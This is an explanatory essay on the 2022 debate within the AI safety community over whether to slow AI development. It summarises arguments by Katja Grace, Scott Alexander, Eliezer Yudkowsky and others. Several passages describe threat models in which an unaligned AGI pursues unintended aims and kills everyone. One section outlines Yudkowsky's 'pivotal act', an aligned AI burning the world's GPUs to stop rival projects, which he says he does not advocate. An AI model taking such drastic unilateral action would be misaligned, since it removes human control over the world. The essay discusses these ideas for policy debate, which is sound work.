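# The 2022 essays that argued for considering a slowdown of AI, and the replies to them

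## The AI safety community and the essays of 2022

In 2022 several writers who thought that advanced artificial intelligence might kill everyone began to argue in public about whether anyone should try to slow its development. In the year's best-known essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on 22 December, Katja Grace (2022) argued that the people most afraid of AI had dismissed slowing it down without thinking much about it. Grace ran AI Impacts, a small group that studies how AI may develop, and she was writing largely about her own friends and colleagues. She did not claim to have shown that a slowdown would work. She tentatively guessed that some efforts to slow AI were worth making, and argued more firmly that the idea deserved the same ambition that these people brought to other daunting problems.

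Those friends and colleagues belonged to the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and writers who work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Much of their public conversation took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. By 2022 the community was large enough that Grace warned readers her experience might differ from that of people in Washington, or just in other conversations in Berkeley.

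### What the community feared

The fear concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. Engineers build modern AI systems by starting with a huge number of random numerical connections and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the results, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line. They mostly do not understand the inner workings of the systems this produces. Grace suspected that many people outside the field did not know this and would worry more if they did.

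The usual argument is that a superhuman system made in this way will probably end up with aims that nobody wanted and will pursue them hard, eventually causing human extinction.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, and the technical research on that problem is also called alignment. The most pessimistic prominent figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, one of the oldest organisations in the field. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky (2022) said he would accept any method that gave a significant chance of there being any survivors. This looks like a very low bar, but he thought even this was too hard for the field as it stood. He thought success was possible in principle, and supposed that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain simple ideas that worked.

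Researchers approached alignment in different ways. MIRI had spent years on abstract theory about idealised agents, with little connection to the systems that companies were building. Others hoped to use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, step by step. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a critical survey of the field, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) had little faith in the abstract work and thought the stepwise plan too uncertain to rely on alone.

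Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful, as opposed to safer. Nearly every argument about slowing AI is about slowing capabilities research while alignment research continues.

The AI safety community disagreed about how great the danger was. A LessWrong reader summed up Yudkowsky's view as a better than 99% chance that AGI built right then would kill humanity. Grace thought the danger was much smaller. She cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance of human extinction from AI, and said that about half of the researchers surveyed were more pessimistic than she was. When someone else on LessWrong claimed that alignment researchers agreed that AGI built at that moment would almost certainly turn out badly, another reader denied that any such consensus existed. A person could therefore favour considering a slowdown without being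 nearly certain of doom, as Grace did.

### Safety researchers inside the AI companies

People with these fears stayed close to the companies building AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten many of them read, described this with a comic analogy in an essay of 8 August, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released as audio the next day. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists formed a single "fossil fuel community", in which Exxon did fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace did fossil fuel safety, and everyone went to the same parties.

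Alexander wrote that AI safety already worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT. He also called these the two biggest companies working on AI capabilities. Some laboratories did work that combined safety and capabilities. He granted that the people there probably thought the arrangement made sense, since the people who build aeroplanes also try to stop them crashing. But many in AI safety believed that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, and that failing to do so could end the world.

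The safety community's ties to capabilities work were personal as well as institutional. Grace noted that many safety people had gone into capabilities work and that some ran capabilities organisations. When Alexander imagined a more hostile attitude, the mildest form he could think of was to "glare a little at your friend" who takes a capabilities job. One LessWrong reader described meeting yet another capabilities researcher, who was a guest at a fellowship for effective altruists funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

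People who worked in the same building did not necessarily hold the same beliefs, though. In April, *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* (lc, 2022) had proposed persuading leading AGI researchers to stop. Its pseudonymous author, lc, had already tried such a conversation with members of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that builds open language models, and it had gone tolerably well. A commenter on the essay cautioned against generalising from this, writing that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI thought alignment less important than people at EleutherAI did, and that accusing them of hastening everyone's death would go badly. lc agreed that each company would need its own approach.

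Some members of the community worked on governance rather than technical research. Another reader in the same discussion pointed lc to this work and named the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI. These groups aimed their outreach mostly at governments, to some extent at AI laboratories, and hardly at all at the general public. Part of the reasoning was that governments in a crisis turn to experts they already trust, so the groups should become those experts, and a history of noisy campaigning might prevent this. Technical research still had higher standing, and according to the same reader, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, ranked it above governance.

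### Three senses of "slowing AI"

Grace used the phrase broadly, and a good deal of later disagreement turns on how broadly. She counted any of these:

1. Reducing the general pace of AI progress. This would happen, for instance, if funding for AI as a whole declined.
2. Shifting effort from work that leads more directly to dangerous outcomes towards other work. If very large models came to worry enough people, researchers and money might move to other projects.
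3. Halting a category of work until there is strong reason to think it safe. AI researchers might agree that certain systems posed catastrophic risks and leave them unbuilt until that changed. For a system that was dangerous by its nature, the halt could be permanent.

AI can slow down in one sense without slowing down in another. If half the people training giant language models switched to narrow medical systems, that would be a slowdown in the second sense, even if total spending on AI stayed the same. Grace deliberately included measures that are meant to improve safety and cause delays only as a side effect.

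She also conceded that people were already giving parts of this serious attention under other names. They discussed "differential progress", which is roughly the second sense, and made plans to coordinate on a slowdown later, such as when a company was about to deploy a dangerous system. She found that work on slowing AI now, plainly described as such, was missing. She thought people around her winced at the phrase and would only look at examples once somebody had relabelled them.

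Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, thought Grace defined "slowing down AI" too broadly. He replied on the EA Forum about five hours after peterhartree (2022) posted a link to her essay there, in *Katja Grace: Let's think about slowing down AI*. He considered cutting investment in computing power, moving people into safety work, restraint in deployment and agreement on best practice a very mixed set of measures, and thought much of this was already happening. He would have limited the term to reducing the rate at which the best or the average AI capabilities in the world improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. He agreed with Grace that little work existed on slowing down AI in that narrower sense.

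If a company finishes a powerful new model and then holds it back for a year of testing, Grace would call that a slowdown, or close to one. She gave shared norms about when to pause deployment as an example of the boring measures that people forget when they hear about slowing down AI. Under Brundage's definition, the delay is not a slowdown because the capability already exists.

Another reader, Seo Sanghyeon, argued to Brundage that less deployment would mean less revenue and therefore less funding, which would slow progress. Brundage answered that the link had historically been weak. He said cheaper computing had come mostly from the general progress of the chip industry, from video games and from less advanced AI products, and that DeepMind's owner treated it as a long-term investment that did not need to earn money straight away. He added more than once that this might be changing. His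 objection to the vocabulary is fair, but it depends partly on how companies paid for AI in 2022.

### Declining to speed AI up, and trying to slow it down

In 2022, an AI safety researcher could comfortably say that nobody should speed up AI, an attitude that Grace described as popular. Her list of things that slowing AI might involve begins with not devoting one's life or one's millions to AI progress, which she marked as something people often considered already.

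The rest of the list concerns what other people do. It includes persuading researchers, funders and chip makers to stop too, putting pressure on those who disagree through negotiation, payment or public reproof, and regulating the supply of computing power. She said people had dismissed this part, for reasons that ranged from the risk of losing an arms race to the risk of losing friends. The two parts overlap somewhat, since a laboratory that stops publishing useful results is both declining to help its rivals and slowing them, but most of the dispute is clearly about the second.

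People in the AI safety community gave conflicting accounts of whether actively slowing AI was a taboo subject. lc said it was. Some readers recognised the feeling at once, and one described an inhibition like the one that stops you asking a stranger a silly question. Others were baffled. One had discussed the idea with various people, on and off, for five years and said that those people took it seriously even where they disagreed. By the end of that exchange, the claim had weakened from a taboo to some odd resistance when the subject came up. Eight months later, Grace called it a "quasi-taboo".

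Rafael Harth (2022) made a narrower complaint in *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, published on the same day as lc's essay. He asked why, if MIRI was nearly certain that alignment would fail, the alternatives were not even part of the conversation. One reply was that MIRI had considered coordinating to ban or slow capabilities research and had concluded that it was practically impossible. Harth answered that, in that case, he would very much like to see the reasoning published.

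Alexander's recollection is also hard to reconcile with Grace's, in which the community's customary answer was "of course not". In a March 2023 note, he said he wrote his August essay, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, because somebody was publishing a call to slow AI every few weeks. He recalled that everyone agreed with these calls, but none of them contained specifics and nothing got done.

The accounts are consistent if one distinguishes agreeing with the idea from working on it. People could vote for an essay, or think about the idea privately for years, while no organisation pursued it. All of this testimony comes from a small circle of forum regulars, most of whom wanted more discussion, so it deserves somewhat less weight. It is better evidence that hardly anyone was working on an active slowdown than that anyone had forbidden the subject.

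### The order of the texts

The public argument began in earnest in the first week of April. Yudkowsky posted his "Death With Dignity" essay, in which he wrote as though MIRI had given up on survival, at 00:43 UTC on 2 April. It was still April Fools' Day in California, and readers argued about how much of the essay was a joke. lc's essay followed three days later and became the month's top-voted LessWrong post, with about twice the score of Yudkowsky's. Other posts on the forum that week discussed new AI capabilities, including DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and a new Google language model with 540 billion parameters.

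Later in the year Alexander surveyed the arguments, and Grace then answered him in an interview on Michaël Trazzi's podcast *The Inside View*. Alexander had linked to the interview by 18 September, and said he was not sure she really disagreed with him, since he had meant only to give an overview. In November Thomas Larsen and co-authors argued for "buying time", or delaying dangerous AI so that alignment research has longer to succeed. In December Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation Open Philanthropy was a major funder of AI safety, wrote about the dilemma of a careful developer with careless rivals.

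| Date in 2022 | Who | Text or event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Yudkowsky | "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" |
| 5 April | lc | Essay on persuading AGI researchers to stop |
| 5 April | Harth | Essay asking for alternatives to alignment research |
| June | Yudkowsky | "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" |
| 8 August | Alexander | "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" |
| September, by the 18th | Grace and Trazzi | Interview, partly a reply to Alexander |
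| 5 November | Larsen and co-authors | Essay on buying time |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Release of ChatGPT |
| 22 December | Grace | "Let's think about slowing down AI" |
| December, by the 23rd | Karnofsky | "Racing Through a Minefield" |

Grace's essay appeared in late December, three weeks after ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a subject of ordinary conversation, but it was not a reaction to the chatbot. Grace wrote that she had been discussing the matter with people for "the past many months", and the September interview already contained her central doubt about whether AI was an arms race. The essay never mentions ChatGPT. The only language model in it is the older GPT-3, which she credits in a footnote with helping to inspire her list of technologies that people have held back. Her readers had already had time with ChatGPT, however, and it is hard to say how much that contributed to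 the essay's welcome.

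## The case against trying to slow AI before December 2022

Grace's list of the reasons she had heard for leaving AI progress alone begins with three from Scott Alexander's August 2022 essay: a slowdown would hand the lead to less careful developers, coordinating the whole world is extremely hard, and campaigning against AI companies would alienate the safety community's friends inside them. These reasons support the older view, common in the AI safety community before 2023, that actively trying to slow AI was futile or would backfire. The difficulty of coordination suggests futility, while the other two reasons suggest that trying would backfire.

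In the Astral Codex Ten essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Alexander answered the question readers most often asked him about AI safety, which was why the movement did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. He thought such hostility could work, noting that the EU's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

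Alexander began his explanation of why the AI safety community was not fighting AI companies with history, since people worried about AI had founded the leading ones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had talked about pausing as AI approached that level so that the world's best mathematicians could analyse the systems. Alexander speculated that DeepMind had hoped to gather the talent in one place so that nobody would need to race. OpenAI's creation then probably started a race anyway. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to found Anthropic as a more careful alternative, and it raised $580 million, which he wrote came mostly from rationalists and effective altruists.

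### Slowing the careful companies first

This history matters because public shaming works best on companies whose leaders and employees care about safety. In 2022 Alexander thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down, or their employees grumbled and quit, the lead would pass to companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. He asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044. OpenAI would probably try whatever half-finished alignment methods existed by then, even if they cost time and money, whereas Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible".

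This argument that slowing AI is harmful depends on three things all being true. The pressure has to fall mainly on careful companies, careless companies have to be close enough behind to overtake them, and the winner's attitude to safety has to matter more than what alignment researchers could do with four more years. Alexander made a decent case that the pressure would be uneven, but he was openly undecided about the value of the extra years. He said that he had made up his dates and that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060. His example would then favour the campaign, since, as he said, thirty more years could produce alignment methods good enough for sceptical companies to adopt.

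Readers on the EA Forum raised the same worry about government regulation, in response to a link to a LessWrong post. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, by the pseudonymous user "Norman Borlaug", proposed deliberate overregulation. One reader warned that if AI slowed in the countries where safety-minded people had influence, those countries would fall behind and that influence would matter much less. Responsible companies might also follow the rules more faithfully than their domestic rivals, and so slow down more. The reader added that alignment research may become more productive as AGI gets closer, in which case regulating the leader uses up the most valuable research time before the second-placed developer catches up. The reader called these points unoriginal, which suggests that they were already standard.

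Another reader pointed out that this reasoning also applies to voluntary caution. A company that lets safety concerns slow it down will fall behind too, so without regulation it is unclear how much good safety-minded employees can do. The first reader replied that a company in the lead loses its place only if it slows by more than that lead. This is a sensible answer, but it also limits the original objection, because a careful developer two years ahead could presumably spend one of those years on safety and still be ahead of Facebook.

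### Coordinating with everyone else

National regulation would at least apply to every company in a country, not only the conscientious ones. Alexander took this option seriously and imagined a coalition of algorithmic fairness advocates, conservatives hostile to technology, trade unions and opponents of surveillance. He also considered working with the big companies on rules that would let only three of them research AGI, slowly and carefully. He called himself a sort of libertarian and hated the idea, but said he would accept it if necessary. Limits on training data were another possibility, because privacy advocates were already asking who owned the data.

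He called China the biggest problem. American rules do not bind Chinese developers, and the Chinese government treated leadership in AI as a matter of national security. So he added a third choice to his question, in which China reaches superintelligence in 2048. He thought an agreement between the two countries was possible in principle but sounded really hard. When he said this to people in AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

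Alexander still thought coordination was difficult, but he no longer concluded that people should therefore prefer technical work. The difficulty makes coordination a poor use of effort only if there is an easier way to survive. Grace had heard a stronger objection from other people, who said it was practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone any real fraction of humanity. If so, a coordinated slowdown would be impossible, or nearly so, but they were guessing about persuasion, and Grace's own conversations had gone much better.

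A failed attempt at coordination could also leave the world worse off than no attempt. The EA Forum reader who worried about falling behind suggested that if American overregulation let China catch up just as AI was becoming important to the economy and the military, American policymakers might "hit the gas". This would undo some of the delay and might start an international race with weaker safety standards than before.

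### Losing allies in the companies

Alexander described AI companies and alignment researchers as being in a sort of alliance, and asked whether the researchers should keep it or turn on the companies. The companies employed safety teams that did good work, funded them well and gave them access to the newest models, but might stop if the researchers turned on them. Safety research also needed recruits, mostly from among students, academics and open-source programmers who liked AI and felt neutral or positive about safety. If the safety community turned against their field, these people might come to see that community the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

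Alexander thought the argument for betraying the companies was "pretty slim, actually", because doing so would damage the nearest and friendliest ones, barely affect the rest, and lose all these advantages. He was arguing against open hostility, not against slowing AI in general, and some of the advantages he wanted to protect were themselves ways of slowing it. One team was trying to get the companies to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results. Hassabis sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down when it got close to superintelligence, and Alexander hoped other companies would join him. In Grace's broad sense of "slowdown", Alexander was recommending one that the companies had agreed to.

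The weak point is whether the allies would actually help, and Alexander himself had doubts about that. He did not know whether DeepMind's early ideals still influenced the company, since Google had been taking away its autonomy. He thought Anthropic would probably start building the kind of thing its founders had warned about eventually. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was working on it, or that it might be a secret.

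*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply on the blog of Grace's own organisation, AI Impacts, offered a less strategic explanation for the alliance. According to the reply, safety and capabilities researchers shared a belief that most other people do not hold, that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for getting there. They mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to align the AGI. The reply compared safety researchers to environmentalists who accept fossil fuels and want pipelines that leak less. The writer wanted more people to act like renewable energy advocates, by pursuing long life or abundant energy directly and refusing to accept that AGI was inevitable. This does not refute Alexander's calculation about allies, but it helps explain why people in the alliance would find the calculation convincing.

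### Yudkowsky's time limit

Yudkowsky's objection was much bleaker. He did not think that alignment was on course to succeed if the careful companies stayed in front, so he had little reason to protect their lead. His complaint was that stopping them would not stop anyone else. The premises, mostly from *AGI Ruin*, run roughly as follows:

1. The chips used to train AI are everywhere, and researchers constantly improve and publish the algorithms.
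2. The ability to build a world-destroying AGI therefore spreads fast. Two years after the leading developer has it, five others will have it too.
3. As time goes on, weaker and weaker developers can do the same with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power.
4. Somebody will go ahead. Yudkowsky noted that people who openly disdained all talk of AGI safety ran some large laboratories, and gave Facebook's as an example.
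5. A single unaligned AGI is enough to kill everyone, and nobody gets a second attempt.

It follows that if every powerful developer refrains, this delays the deadline for solving alignment but does not remove it. In a passage of his "Death With Dignity" essay that Grace quoted, he wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's lab would destroy the world "a year(?) later". The question mark is his, and he was right to include it. Elsewhere, in *AGI Ruin*, the interval is six months for Facebook, a year for an open-source group, and six months or three years for developers in general. He gave no calculation for any of these figures. They are an expert's impressions of how fast AI spreads, and they matter a lot because if the nearest rival were ten years behind, the leader could gain a decade by stopping.

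If only the leading developer stops, AI is delayed until the next developer catches up, which Yudkowsky estimated would take a year or two. If all the powerful developers stop, the delay lasts until weaker ones can afford to build the same thing. Yudkowsky put no number on this longer delay. Grace doubted that it would be short, since regulation and public distaste have often held technologies back for far more than a couple of years.

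He was also pessimistic about what researchers could do with extra time. He thought alignment was so hard because it had a deadline and also had to work on the first critical try, and that either condition alone would have been a terrifying challenge by historical standards. He believed that human scientists could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but a delay would give them more time but no retries. If removing the deadline would still leave a problem that could easily kill everyone, then moving it back by twelve months probably adds very little to the chance of survival.

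This makes a short delay a poor use of effort, though not harmful or entirely worthless. On the EA Forum, one reader wrote that slowing AI would be irrelevant if AGI was bound to be malevolent and research could not fix it. Another replied that slowing AI would be very good in that case, and that everyone in AI safety should switch to doing so. The second reader seems right by ordinary values, because if AGI is going to kill everyone whatever researchers do, a year's delay would give humanity another year of life.

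Yudkowsky also accepted that restraint would remove the deadline if progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He did not expect governments to arrange this, so he thought whoever first built an aligned AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single action drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, though he said he did not advocate it. His premises therefore rule out survival through the restraint of a few companies, but not through a worldwide halt, which he set aside because of a separate judgement about politics. That judgement could change, and in its April newsletter MIRI (2024) reported that it had become relatively more hopeful about international agreements to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

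His argument also fits badly with Alexander's worry about handing Facebook the lead, so someone who opposes a slowdown for both reasons cannot simply add them together. If DeepMind's AGI and Facebook's AGI would both kill everyone, the careful companies lose nothing important by falling behind. That worry is most persuasive to people who think a careful developer has a fair chance of success.

### Byrnes on regulation

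Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quoted, thought that trying to slow AGI research through regulation would fail, because politicians, voters, lobbyists and businesses all like scientific research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would also be "massively counterproductive", because AI researchers would come to see safety researchers as enemies, morons, weirdos or Luddites.

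The two arguments are stronger together. A campaign for regulation brings benefits only if it succeeds, but it may make enemies as soon as it begins. If success is very unlikely, even a moderate loss of goodwill could make the campaign a mistake.

Byrnes's prediction that attempts to slow AI would fail is the less convincing half of his argument. Nuclear power creates jobs, and genetically modified crops came out of scientific research, yet Alexander cited both as industries that regulation had effectively stopped. Popular support for research in general does not protect every technology. AI might still be harder to regulate than either, but Byrnes's stated reason does not show that it is.

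The prediction of a backlash is more plausible, and several people made it without tying it to regulation. Alexander feared losing recruits, and Grace reported that Yudkowsky worried about alienating the top AI laboratories by spreading fear. None of them offered much evidence about how AI researchers would react. AI researchers would also have less reason to blame the safety community for a law that trade unions or privacy groups had demanded.

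Grace had heard another objection to regulation, that regulators do not understand advanced AI and so could not achieve the results they wanted. This is a reason to expect clumsy rules, which are a problem for a plan that needs precise rules but much less of a problem if the aim is simply to slow a broad area of work.

### Beckstead's calculation

All of these arguments are based on the assumption that later AI is better, other things being equal. Nick Beckstead, who was working on research priorities for Open Philanthropy, questioned that assumption in GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015). The title is Nick Bostrom's term for speeding up some technologies relative to others according to their effect on risk. Beckstead suggested that safe advanced AI could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. If people survive the arrival of advanced AI,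 getting it sooner would leave them exposed to those dangers for fewer years.

Beckstead built a simple model from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, of which 5 percentage points came from advanced AI, leaving 14 points for all other causes. He spread these 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and assumed that safe AI would make the other risks negligible once it arrived. In this model, each year sooner that safe AI arrives removes 14/85, or about 0.16, percentage points of other risk.

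Faster AI presumably makes AI itself more dangerous, because people have less time to prepare. The two effects cancel when the risk from AI rises by this fraction of its starting value:

(years of speed-up ÷ 85) × (all other risk ÷ risk from AI)

With the conference's figures, one year of speed-up breaks even if it raises the risk from AI by about 3.3% of its value, which means from 5% to roughly 5.16%. Anything less and the speed-up lowers total risk. The answer changes a great deal with the assumed ratio between the risk from AI and all other risks:

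| Risk from AI compared with all other risks | Break-even rise in AI risk, 1 year sooner | 5 years sooner | 10 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 11.76% | 58.82% | 117.65% |
| Equal | 1.18% | 5.88% | 11.76% |
| Ten times as large | 0.12% | 0.59% | 1.18% |

Beckstead gave an example in which speeding up is better than delay. If it takes 20 more years of safety research to halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, each year of research reduces the risk by 0.125 percentage points on average. That is less than the 0.16 points that a year's exposure to other risks adds. But the starting risk from AI is very uncertain. If it is 10%, and 20 years of research still halves it, each year of research reduces the risk by 0.25 points on average, and delay is better.

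He concluded that the net effect of faster AI was unclear. He had little confidence in the conference's estimates, and guessed that the participants were unusually worried. Other risks will probably not be spread evenly over the century. If a dangerous technology is due in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, bringing AI forward to 2045 makes no difference to the danger from that technology. AI might do much to protect people from biological weapons but rather little against nuclear ones. The model also covers only extinction, and leaves out who builds AI first and how stable the world is when they do.

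In the comments Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, put the risk from AI at close to ten times all the other risks combined. On that estimate, a one-year speed-up would be worthwhile only if it raised AI risk by less than about 0.12% in relative terms, so he thought speeding AI up was still inadvisable under the model. He added that narrower AI systems might help small groups do destructive things before any protective superintelligence arrived.

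Beckstead's argument is the only one in this section that implies a slowdown could be harmful even if it were perfectly executed and every country and company took part. It mainly persuades people who think AI is a modest share of the total danger, and few of those most afraid of AI thought so. As of 2022, Grace had not heard it recently. Alexander found a similar argument in Sam Altman's explanation for founding OpenAI, which mentioned asteroids. Alexander pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an extinction-level asteroid at 0.0001% per century and the risk from AI at 10%, and suggested that Altman would do better to talk about plagues or nuclear war.

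## Katja Grace's case for considering a slowdown

Grace wrote most of her essay as replies to people who had already rejected the idea of slowing down AI. She thought that anyone who fears AI might kill everyone should start from a strong "probably" when asking whether to slow its development. People around her usually answered "of course not" and then stopped thinking about it. If their reasons for stopping are bad, the answer remains "probably" until somebody checks it.

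This meant she did not have to show that any particular measure would work, and she mostly did not try. Near the end she wrote that she could go either way on whether any near-term measure was a good idea. She still seemed unsure in a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, where she said that lately she had mostly been thinking about whether slowing AI was actually good, and what form it should take. By April 2024 she was firmer. In *The first future and the best future* (Grace, 2024), she wrote that a slowdown seemed to her worth trying for, and that great care might be worth more than speed even with no risk of extinction, because the first systems people build will shape the later ones.

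Grace's "probably" comes from a rule of thumb that the less you have thought about a question, the more you should stick to the robustly good option. She considered slowing a dangerous technology to be good on almost any view of the world, whereas speeding up an arms race between superpowers is good only if a detailed theory is right, and terrible if it is wrong. For example, if it has only just occurred to you to take out a large loan for a fancy car, you probably shouldn't, but after a month's thought you might have good reason to believe you are the rare exception.

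Readers disagreed about which option is the robust one. One pointed out that many people close to the US government would call it obviously good to stay ahead of China in every technology, and would see extinction from AI as the exotic theory. Another, who had read an early draft and liked most of the arguments, thought technology had done so much for humanity that there should be a huge presumption against stopping almost any of it. Grace's rule depends on AI being dangerous, which plenty of people deny, but she was writing for people who already feared that AI would kill everyone, and they can hardly reject her rule on those grounds.

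### The double standard of ambition

An early passage of the essay is a mock dialogue about the history of the AI safety community. One group says that AI might kill everyone, so they should design a godlike AI of perfect goodness to prevent it. Others say this sounds ambitious, and the first group agrees but replies that it is important and that they are extremely smart. After a decade and a half, they give up because it is pretty hard. When the others suggest stopping the dangerous AI instead, the first group replies that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they are arrogant but not delusional.

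Grace said that her strongest view was perhaps that people should not hold technical and political work on AI risk to such different standards. Enormous difficulties in technical alignment made people enthusiastic about enormous efforts, but they took difficulty in politics as a reason to stop. She thought the technical task was at least comparably hard, since somebody has to design an acceptably safe version of a machine that could take over the world before anyone else designs a dangerous one. It wasn't obvious to her that persuading people to hold off would be much harder.

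There are some decent excuses for the double standard. People who are good at mathematics and bad at politics may reasonably have more hope of solving a hard technical problem than of passing a law, even if the law would be easier. One reader thought the community saw itself this way and was right about its talents, but wrong to stay out of politics because of them. Another complained that the dialogue exaggerates the community's ambitions, since huge companies were building the godlike AI while safety researchers separately worked out how to aim it. This is a fair description of many researchers, but not of Yudkowsky, whose pivotal act was supposed to stop every other AI project in the world.

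Grace's comparison leaves out a more serious difference, which is what happens if the work fails. An alignment researcher whose theory fails has mostly wasted their own time, but a failed campaign for regulation might, as Byrnes warned, make enemies of AI researchers. The campaign may therefore deserve more caution even if the two projects are equally difficult.

The Hear This Idea hosts asked Grace whether people who call for a slowdown too early would use up a fixed stock of trust. She thought social capital works more like a bet, in that people who ask for a slowdown have more influence the next time if it goes well. She expected to win the bet, because AI would probably continue to look frightening and because nobody was close to giving the public what it wants, such as a way to find out why an AI system made a decision about their lives.

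Grace was also fairly relaxed about a campaign that fails in public. She had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and thought that even if it failed, the attention would help the next attempt. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the public, whereas Byrnes's warning was about AI researchers.

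### Technologies that people have held back

Grace disputed the common assumption that technology follows a fixed path, so that trying to avoid any part of it is both futile and extreme. She argued that the world pursues hardly any technologies. Nobody makes machines for spreading caviar on roads, for example, because nobody has a reason to want one. If an unaligned superintelligence would very probably destroy the world as soon as its makers asked it to do something, it is at least as useless to them as the caviar machine. They might still build it by mistake, but no deep economic force is pushing them to.

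Grace saw that this wouldn't satisfy everyone. The people in charge might firmly but wrongly believe that the machine would be wonderful, or the harm might come late enough that building it was in their interest, especially if they cared a lot about a chance at scientific success. So she turned to technologies that she guessed were worth a lot of money but that people had developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics.

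Her list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), new recreational drugs, human cloning and much of medicine. She wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year, for about thirty years. She also included much of the science of human beings, partly because she had recently run a survey and thought that ethics and data-protection rules accounted for perhaps more than half of the work.

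One item is research on recombinant DNA, or DNA spliced from different organisms, which Grace described in more detail to Hear This Idea. In the 1970s some scientists were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Somebody noticed that *E. coli* spreads from person to person, so a strain that caused cancer could be a global disaster. A group of scientists called for a moratorium on that class of research, and it held even though many of their colleagues opposed it. She recalled one opponent arguing, roughly, that scientists go into the jungle and sometimes the tiger eats them.

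The scientists then met at Asilomar in California and sorted experiments into classes, each with its own precautions. Fairly safe work had basic rules, such as not sucking up samples by mouth. As she remembered it, nobody was allowed to do the experiments in the top class. The researchers proposed and agreed on all this themselves, before anyone had been hurt.

Human genetic modification is a closer parallel to international competition over AI. Grace wrote that countries barely pursue it even though it would make them more competitive, and that as far as she knew they had never explicitly agreed to hold back. A scientist in China went to prison for using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to produce edited babies. The countries' restraint is some evidence against the view that any valuable technology will set off a race between them.

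Grace thought the economic forces behind technology were weaker than people suppose, even where nobody is resisting them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She tentatively suggested that people who worry about AI treat any force, however weak, as if it were unlimited. If a delay can't last forever, they count it as no delay, and if a regulation would miss one dangerous project, they call it worthless. She admitted that this might be unfair.

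People can easily underestimate how often technologies are held back. A co-host of Hear This Idea compared this to a bookshelf, where you notice a new book sooner than a missing one. Grace added that people who call AI unstoppable because it is so valuable often also complain about how much valuable medicine the FDA holds up.

The hosts also asked whether people had ever slowed down something really dangerous, as opposed to just being too cautious. In response, she described Asilomar, but conceded that she did not know how dangerous those experiments were. Her list is therefore good evidence that societies can stop profitable work, but much weaker evidence that they stop the right work. A society that holds back vaccines out of excessive caution can also hold back AI, but its judgment about AI might be no better.

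### Ordinary measures

Grace thought that when people heard "slow down AI" they pictured either terrorism or an implausibly utopian global agreement, and understandably changed the subject. Most of the measures she listed are mundane. Some are forms of publicity, such as going on television, writing opinion pieces and science fiction, or building convincing demonstrations of the danger. She expected that if people widely condemned AI progress, this would influence many separate decisions about jobs, laboratory policies and laws.

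Other measures are for people who already work on AI. Researchers who suspect that their work might kill everyone could organise and agree not to do it. Funders could support research to understand current models before anyone builds larger ones. Laboratories could agree in advance, Asilomar style, to take steps such as bringing in outside checks, changing an experiment or dropping a line of research in particular situations. To limit computing power, governments could regulate chip production and trade, sellers could choose their customers, and someone with enough money could buy up the supply.

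Her most unusual suggestion was a scientific journal that would check a result and announce that it had accepted the paper, but withhold the details. Scientists publish partly to get credit for being first, so they give up a reward if they keep quiet. The journal would therefore record who was first, for release later, and pay people to take part.

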